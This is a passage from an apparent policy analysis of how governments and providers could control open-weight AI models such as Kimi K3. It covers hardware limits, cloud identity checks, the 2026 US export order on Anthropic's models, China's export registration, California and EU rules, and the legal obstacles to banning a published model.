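| K3 at exactly 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 31 hours | 18 |
| K3 as published | 1,561 GB | 35 hours | 20 |

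The Mac generates about three tokens a second. vLLM reached 370 for a single user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, using a small model to predict several tokens ahead. At those speeds, a million tokens would take almost four days on the Mac and about 45 minutes on the chips. Someone who needs one good answer can wait for the Mac, but attacking thousands of companies at once probably still requires a data centre, so control over hardware limits large-scale misuse better than it limits a single use.

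### How soon small models catch up

Developers can also get similar abilities from a much smaller model through distillation, which trains the small model on a large one's answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Llama-3.1-8B, from July 2024, got 26% right. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1 got 61% in May 2025, about the same as OpenAI's closed o1-mini in September 2024. The score for a model of this size more than doubled in ten months with no increase in the hardware needed to hold it, although distillation does not explain the whole improvement because DeepSeek also started from a newer base model, Qwen3.

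In August 2025, Epoch estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag may be longer in everyday use, because developers may tune small models for particular benchmarks. If the estimate still holds, models that match the best closed ones of June 2026 will run on a gaming card between December 2026 and June 2027, or somewhat later if the benchmarks overstate what small models can do.

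Open-weight models that need more hardware arrive sooner. Epoch AI found that the best of them had been four months behind the best closed models on its overall index since January 2026. *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's findings, put the delay at six to seven months for cyberattacks and other security work in October 2026. But *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's index has the same bias, the actual overall gap would be seven or eight months.

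Even with this delay, open models can do serious harm. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. At that price, an attacker could rent the hardware, so it matters whether the company renting it out knows its customers.

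### Identity checks on cloud customers

The United States proposed such checks in January 2024. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the idea to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into American government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. The order required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Companies objected, and the work stalled until the Biden administration revived it with a new emphasis on AI.

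The proposed rule would have required cloud companies to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, telephone number and network addresses. They would also have had to find out who ultimately owned the account, so that a customer could not hide behind a shell company. The rule would also have covered resellers, which buy computing power from a large provider and sell it on.

If a cloud company learned that a foreign customer was going to train a large AI model, it would have had to tell the Commerce Department:

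- how much computing power the training would use
- when it would start and finish
- what kind of model it was
- how the customer protected its systems, and whether anyone had broken into them.

The department could then order the company to close a dangerous customer's account or refuse to open one. This would also have helped it enforce its export controls on chips. The United States had stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent them through the cloud.

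Cloud companies are much easier to regulate than people who copy files. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world cloud market in 2024, so a rule binding those three would have covered most of the rented hardware. They already had accounts and payment records for their customers.

But the reports to the government covered training, not running a finished model. A foreign customer who rented eight B300 chips to run K3 would have appeared in the cloud company's records, but the government would not have learned of it without asking. A customer could also have avoided the rule by buying the machines or by renting from Huawei or Alibaba, which compete with the American companies in some countries.

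Allison and Triolo also doubted that cloud companies could verify everything the government wanted to know. The companies can see that a customer is using a lot of computing power, but they would probably have to rely on the customer's own account for details of the training and any past break-ins. Although the rule was aimed at foreigners, a company cannot identify its foreign customers without checking the Americans too.

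The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment, and officials hoped to finish the rule by the end of that year. They had not finished it when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had called for the reports on training. Trump's own 2021 order on verifying foreign customers remained in place.

### Whether a provider knows which model a customer runs

A company that sells answers from K3 knows which model it is running, because its own staff loaded the weights. It can log each customer's requests and refuse dangerous ones, as the developer of a closed model can. But if the requests come through a gateway such as OpenRouter, the company may see only the gateway's account, not the person who sent them.

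A company that rents out machines knows much less. It sees that a customer has rented eight B300 chips for three days, and may see 1.56 terabytes arrive from Hugging Face. That download would strongly suggest that the customer is running K3, but a customer could download the weights from another site, or run a different model of about the same size.

The company could compare the checksums of files on the machine with those of known models, but that would find only exact copies. Methods that compare the weights themselves can also recognise modified models, but they require reading the weights, which a customer can encrypt on the disk. Some accelerators can also hide the contents of their memory from the machine's owner, a feature that hospitals and banks have good reasons to want.

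Cloud companies also promise not to look through their customers' data, and many businesses would leave if they broke that promise. A rule requiring companies to identify every customer would therefore be much easier to introduce than one requiring them to identify every model. An investigator who already suspected someone could still use the company's records to learn when that person had rented machines big enough to run K3.

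### The order on Anthropic's models

Anthropic, an American AI company, keeps the weights of its most capable models private and lets people use them only through its own service and those of its partners. It should therefore have been much better able than Moonshot to control who used its models, an expectation the US government tested in June 2026.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then used it to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic argued that any sufficiently capable model, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could have found the same weakness.

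On 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and another model, Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to Khawam (2026), *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported the next day that the government had cited national security.

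Foreigners could not download these weights, unlike the encryption software of the 1990s, so the government treated access to the model as the export.

The order was also harder to follow than the old encryption rules, because a network address roughly shows where a user is but not their nationality. A French engineer in Boston on a temporary visa was a foreign person under the order, while an American on holiday in Paris was not. A credit card would not have shown nationality either, since banks issue cards to foreigners.

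Many of Anthropic's customers are companies, so asking customers for passports would not have been enough. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that letting a foreign employee or contractor use a controlled model may count as an export, even if the person reaches it indirectly. They might reach it through a company's internal tool, or through a program that sends the model requests automatically. To comply, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its customers' staff, and perhaps of its customers' customers.

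Such an order leaves almost no room for mistakes. If a service has 600,000 foreign users and its check identifies 99% of them, it still lets in 6,000 people without a licence. A company that breaks the law each time it misses one may prefer to shut down the service. With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have readmitted users who proved that they were American, starting with individuals.

The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access would begin to return on 1 July. Anthropic had worked with the government on the models' safeguards and added a new classifier to block attempts to produce cyberattacks. The classifier is a program that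 screens what users ask for, so it can work without knowing their nationality. Anthropic then restored access gradually (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

So identity checks can fail on a hosted service too. Anthropic had accounts, payment details and a record of every request, but still could not tell which users it was allowed to serve. It could, however, stop serving everyone on the day of the order and add a safeguard before restoring access. The shutdown also cut off Americans, whom the order did not cover, for more than two weeks.

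Moonshot published K3 less than four weeks after the department lifted the order. If the department had objected to K3 instead, it could have told American cloud companies to stop offering the model, and most users would have had to look for a provider abroad. But it could not have made anyone add a classifier to a copy on a Mac Studio, which would have kept running at three tokens a second.

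## Laws that place duties on publishers and hosting sites

Less than three months after Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, China began requiring companies to register certain AI technology before sending it abroad. The United States, California and the European Union have also written rules that affect people who publish or host weights. How workable these rules are depends on who must act, what triggers the duty, and whether complying would require identifying everyone who has a copy.

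### China's interim registration

China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), issued Announcement 48 jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology on 16 October 2026. The ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft, but the ministries ordered companies to start registering exports of the same technologies at once. This duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

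A company must register before it transfers a listed technology to an owner abroad or licenses someone abroad to use it. It must also register if the technology comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

The exporter gives basic details of itself and the recipient, along with the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the export's expected value. It can list several technologies on one form if they go to the same recipient at the same time. Otherwise, it should generally use separate forms.

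These questions suit a contract with a known customer. A company that licenses a model to a hospital in Singapore knows the hospital's name, what it wants the model for and how much it will pay. Before putting the same model on Hugging Face, a company can fill in only its own details. It could enter a value of zero, but it has no recipient to name, and the model may reach every country with an internet connection. The body of the announcement gives no separate instructions for this case.

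Two companies have nevertheless registered open releases. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the registration needed for the open release and overseas licensing of several models, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX* (2026). Some of these models were already out, and MiniMax expected to release others later. It cannot have listed who would download models it had not yet released, so officials must have accepted something less than a list of recipients, perhaps a general description such as "the public" or the name of the host.

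*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also registered, citing a post by an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. The post said the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds more like permission than registration. A developer would probably be unwise to publish before registering.

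In practice, the interim duty seems to work as a release notice, though not necessarily one for each model, since MiniMax covered several at once. The government learns who is publishing and what, but not who receives it. Registration is more demanding than the email that American programmers once sent about encryption code, because the exporter has to describe the technology's use and wait for the registration to go through.

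### What the draft catalogue would change

Once China's revised export catalogue takes effect, companies will need a licence to export restricted technologies and will not be able to export prohibited ones. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson, interviewed in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), said that companies making AI technology open source would get licences automatically and could export almost immediately after reporting.

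The draft restricts a large model that meets any of three thresholds, according to the post that Stan describes:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters
- its capability is in the global top ten.

The developer can look up the first two figures, and neither depends on what happens after the release. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the second threshold. Judging by its name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B does too. Alibaba released that model's weights on 13 August (Lv, 2026, *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*).

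K3 is probably well below the first threshold. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text, and K3 has 104 billion active parameters. To reach 10²⁶ operations, Moonshot would have had to train it on:

10²⁶ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

If Moonshot used 40 trillion tokens, training took about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold. A model that activates only a few of its experts at a time can therefore have an enormous number of parameters without using an enormous amount of computing power, which may be why the drafters also set a limit on parameters.

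The top-ten threshold is harder to apply because a model's rank depends on the test and on what other companies have released. AKE Group's *China* (2026), a risk bulletin, reported that evaluators had placed K3 third among all model families on several composite benchmarks. That puts K3 fairly clearly within the top ten, but a developer whose model ranks eighth on one index and fourteenth on another would have to guess whether it qualifies. Under the interim registration, exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so a cautious developer will register anyway.

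Some of the draft's limits do not depend on size. Developers could not export large models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and would need a licence to export those trained on "important data". The draft would also prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict technology that helps find security vulnerabilities. It is unclear how far this would affect general-purpose models. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox's security fixes into attacks, but Z.ai presumably did not build it only for that purpose.

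The spokesperson said that a company would not need an export licence to offer a restricted model through an API, an app or a website, because the technology would stay in China. Installing the model on a customer's machines abroad would count as an export, though a company that installed it on its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. The US government took the opposite view in its June 2026 order on Anthropic, which applied even to the company's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). China's approach is much easier to comply with, because a company knows where it has sent the weights.

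The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so the government would not expect Moonshot to account for copies of K3 that people downloaded in July. But the exclusion may not cover everything behind a published model. Moonshot could still have unpublished training methods for K3 that it would need a licence to export. That might be one reason MiniMax registered models it had already released, or the company may not have wanted to rely on a draft.

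Small companies may welcome the registration. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) quotes the founder of an AI start-up who said that firms had previously had to judge for themselves what was allowed, so they had been cautious abroad. He expected more developers of open models to follow DeepSeek and MiniMax. The licence is automatic, but if the government later decided to delay or refuse one, it would already have a procedure for doing so, and developers would already be telling it about each model before publication.

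### The American rule on closed weights

The United States came close to requiring licences to export model weights in 2025. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the Framework for AI Diffusion, which created an export-control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An American company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most foreign recipients, though the bureau made exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

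The duty fell on the exporter, who had to know the recipient. That was reasonable for closed weights, because a developer guards them carefully, sends them under contract to only a few data centres, and can list every data centre that has a copy.

The bureau exempted published weights, explaining that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since controlling them would achieve little if anyone could download something better. This second exemption would therefore have covered more closed models each time a developer released a stronger open-weight one.

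American export law generally treats information as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. This could have discouraged developers from controlling who received a powerful model. A developer who posted the model for everyone would have been exempt, while one who approved each recipient and forbade them to pass the weights on might have needed export licences.

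The rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

AKE Group reported that the release of K3 in July 2026 reopened a debate in Washington about whether open-weight models should face restrictions like those on advanced chips. The old rule would not have kept K3 out of the United States, because it controlled exports of closed weights and K3 is an open model that Americans import. A restriction on K3 would have to apply to the Americans who download it or the companies that supply it to them.

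### California's duty to revoke a licence

California's AI Transparency Act applies to a company whose AI generator has more than a million monthly users. It requires the company to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the generator produces, so that people can later check whether they came from AI.

If the company licenses the generator to others, it must require them by contract to keep the disclosure working. If it learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the generator.

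This makes sense for a generator that a company licenses to 30 advertising agencies. But if a developer publishes the weights of an image model and 10,000 people download them, each downloader may be a licensee, and the developer has no list of them. The developer is not automatically in breach, because the duty to revoke begins only when it learns of a particular licensee's change, and it doesn't have to search for changes.

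A developer that learns someone has removed the disclosure may be unable to end that person's licence. Many open models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable copyright licence to anyone who follows its terms. Those terms let people modify the model, including by removing the disclosure. The developer would therefore need a different licence that forbids removing the disclosure and ends if somebody does so. Such a licence would not meet the GNU Project's definition of free software, because it would stop users from changing the program as they wish.

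Even then, revoking the licence might accomplish little. If Alice disables the disclosure and gives the altered model to Bob, the developer can end her licence, but both still have the file. If Alice uses a pseudonym, the developer may not know whom to notify.

California's legislature partly addressed this in 2025 by amending the act to cover hosts. From January 2027, a site that lets Californians download the source code or weights of an image, video or audio generator may not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required disclosures. The host needs to know what the model does, which it can find out by running it, but does not need to know who downloads it.

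However, Hugging Face has almost three million public repositories, and nobody is going to run them all. The word "knowingly" means that the host doesn't have to, but also that an altered model can stay online until somebody complains. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a host that ignored a justified complaint for 30 days could owe $150,000, much more than a large company would spend to comply.

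### The European Union's exemption for open models

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties but not the others.

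To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's structure and use, and the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that allow only research, forbid commercial use, or require some users to buy a separate licence. K3's licence seems to fail this test, because Moonshot requires a separate agreement from larger companies that sell access to the model. Moonshot may therefore lose the exemption because of the condition that lets it charge without counting copies.

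Asking users for personal data before they can download can also matter, because the act's recitals treat the use of such data as a form of payment unless the developer uses it only to improve security or compatibility. A developer who collects email addresses to send security warnings is probably safe, but one who uses them for marketing may not be.

The exemption does not cover developers of models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. K3 would reach that figure after training on about 16 trillion tokens, a tenth of the amount needed to reach China's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the figure or learning that it will. Because this duty depends on training, it could apply before anyone outside the company has a copy of the model.

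Developers of these models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. Reporting is harder once the weights are public. The developer of a closed model can search its own records for misuse, but Moonshot would have to rely on news reports, researchers and complaints to learn what people did with K3 on their own machines. It therefore could not guarantee complete reports.

The Commission's guidelines spare most people who modify a model from the paperwork its developer faces. They treat someone as the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which would be 10²⁵ operations for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. Almost nobody who fine-tunes a model uses close to that much, so regulators do not need a list of everyone who has made a version.

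| Rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Must they know every recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim registration | The exporter | A planned export of listed technology, including an open release | The form has a field for the recipient, but MiniMax registered models before releasing them |
| China's draft catalogue | The exporter | An export of restricted technology | Apparently not for an open release, which gets an automatic licence |
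| US category 4E091 (rescinded) | The exporter of closed weights | Each transfer that needed a licence | Yes, but there were few recipients, and published weights were exempt |
| California's duty to revoke | The developer | Learning that a licensee has disabled the disclosure | No, only the licensee in question |
| California's duty on hosts | The host | Knowingly offering a generator without disclosures | No |
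| EU notice of systemic risk | The developer | Reaching 10²⁵ operations in training | No |

### Whether a government could ban a published model

None of these rules is meant to recall a published model. The obvious objection to banning K3 after its release is that weights spread within minutes, so any order would come too late.

The objection holds for small models. It also holds for large companies, because a data centre with a 10-gigabit connection can download K3 in about 21 minutes. A popular model can also reach many people before a court or an agency acts. gpt-oss-120b averages about 100,000 downloads a day (3 million a month), so even if a host obeyed an order within 24 hours, tens of thousands of copies would still be in circulation.

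An American court considered a similar objection in 2000. Film studios had sued the hacker magazine *2600* for posting DeCSS, a short program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The defendants argued that an injunction would be futile because the program was already all over the internet. Judge Lewis Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but he granted the injunction. He reasoned that if wide distribution were a defence, people would have a strong incentive to spread a forbidden file as fast as possible. The program remained easy to find elsewhere, but a well-known publication could no longer offer it.

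Supporters of a ban can reply that most people use large models through companies, which the government can order to stop. Suppose a share h of all use goes through companies that obey the ban, and a share s of those users then switch to a copy somewhere else. The share of use that continues is:

(1 − h) + h × s

| Group | Use through companies that obey (h) | Users who switch to another copy (s) | Use that continues |
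|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary businesses | 95% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Determined attackers | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two groups is probably real. A bank's lawyers would not let it use a banned model, even if its engineers could easily find one. Someone planning a cyberattack is already breaking the law, and can rent hardware abroad or use a smaller version at home.

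Whether a ban is worthwhile therefore depends on its purpose. An 85% cut in American businesses' use of Chinese models would be a success if the government wanted them to stop relying on those models. But if it wanted to stop a few people from using K3 to attack hospitals, cutting the attackers' use by 10% would be nearly useless, and the hospitals would lose a model they might have used to defend themselves. The encryption controls of the 1990s had the same uneven effect.

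A host would also have to recognise modified copies of the banned model, and the tests for these wrongly flag some unrelated models. A host facing heavy penalties for every missed copy might remove everything the tests flagged. Making hosts liable only after a specific complaint would lead them to remove fewer unrelated models but leave more copies of the banned one online.

The United States has already tried enforcement through intermediaries. A 2024 law forbade app stores and hosting companies to distribute or support TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The maximum penalty was $5,000 for each American user who got or kept access because of the violation. Apple and Google removed the app in January 2025 and restored it the next month, after the new administration said it would not enforce the law for the time being.

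An incomplete count is less of a problem for a per-user penalty than for a per-copy royalty. A developer who must pay for every copy cannot know that it has paid enough if some copies go uncounted. But a government that can prove only 100,000 of a million users can still demand up to $500 million, which would be enough to deter most companies.

TikTok is easier to control than K3 in one respect. The app gets its videos from servers, so installed copies become useless if those servers shut down. A copy of K3 doesn't depend on such servers, so a ban on supplying it would not disable existing copies.

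### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights would also face a constitutional challenge. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his students, and he sued the government over the export rules. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

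Weights are a less certain case than source code. Programmers read source code, but nobody reads the 2.8 trillion numbers in Moonshot's model to learn what its engineers think, so a judge might conclude that weights are more like a machine than an essay. But researchers publish weights so that others can examine them and check their results, and withholding weights can make a scientific claim impossible to test. Few people would understand the data behind a climate study by reading the numbers either, though people would still object if a government banned publishing it.

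Even if weights count as speech, the government can regulate what they do. The magazine *2600* appealed against Judge Kaplan's injunction and lost in 2001. The appeals court agreed that DeCSS was speech, but held that the government could restrict the program because of what it did when run. The restriction had to serve a substantial interest and not burden much more speech than necessary. A narrow rule on a model that helps people make biological weapons might well pass that test. A ban on every Chinese model above a certain size would be much harder to defend, since it would also cover models used for harmless tasks such as translating recipes and summarising contracts.

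The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, mainly because the government wanted to prevent China from collecting data about 170 million American users. That reason applies to a Chinese chatbot that sends users' requests to servers in China, but hardly to weights on an American's own computer, which send nothing back. The government would need a different reason for banning the weights, such as the risk of cyberattacks or hidden flaws in code the model writes.

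Americans also have some right to receive what foreigners publish. In the early 1960s, the Post Office held back unsealed mail from abroad that officials considered communist propaganda, and delivered it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. For a time, it also kept a list of people who had asked. Corliss Lamont, a publisher in New York, sued after the Post Office detained his copy of the *Peking Review*. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 1965, because people might be afraid to ask the government for something it had labelled propaganda.

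A law that made Americans identify themselves to the government before downloading a Chinese model would be rather similar. The government could answer that a magazine cannot write malicious code, and a court might accept that argument for a dangerous model. But the Court found the card requirement unconstitutional even though the card took only a minute to fill in and nobody was refused.

A release notice avoids this problem because recipients do not have to identify themselves. But the publisher still does, and the Supreme Court has also protected anonymous authors. In 1995 it struck down an Ohio law that required a name on every campaign leaflet. A developer who wanted to publish a model anonymously could rely on that decision, although a company such as OpenAI would have little reason to, since it puts its name on everything it releases.
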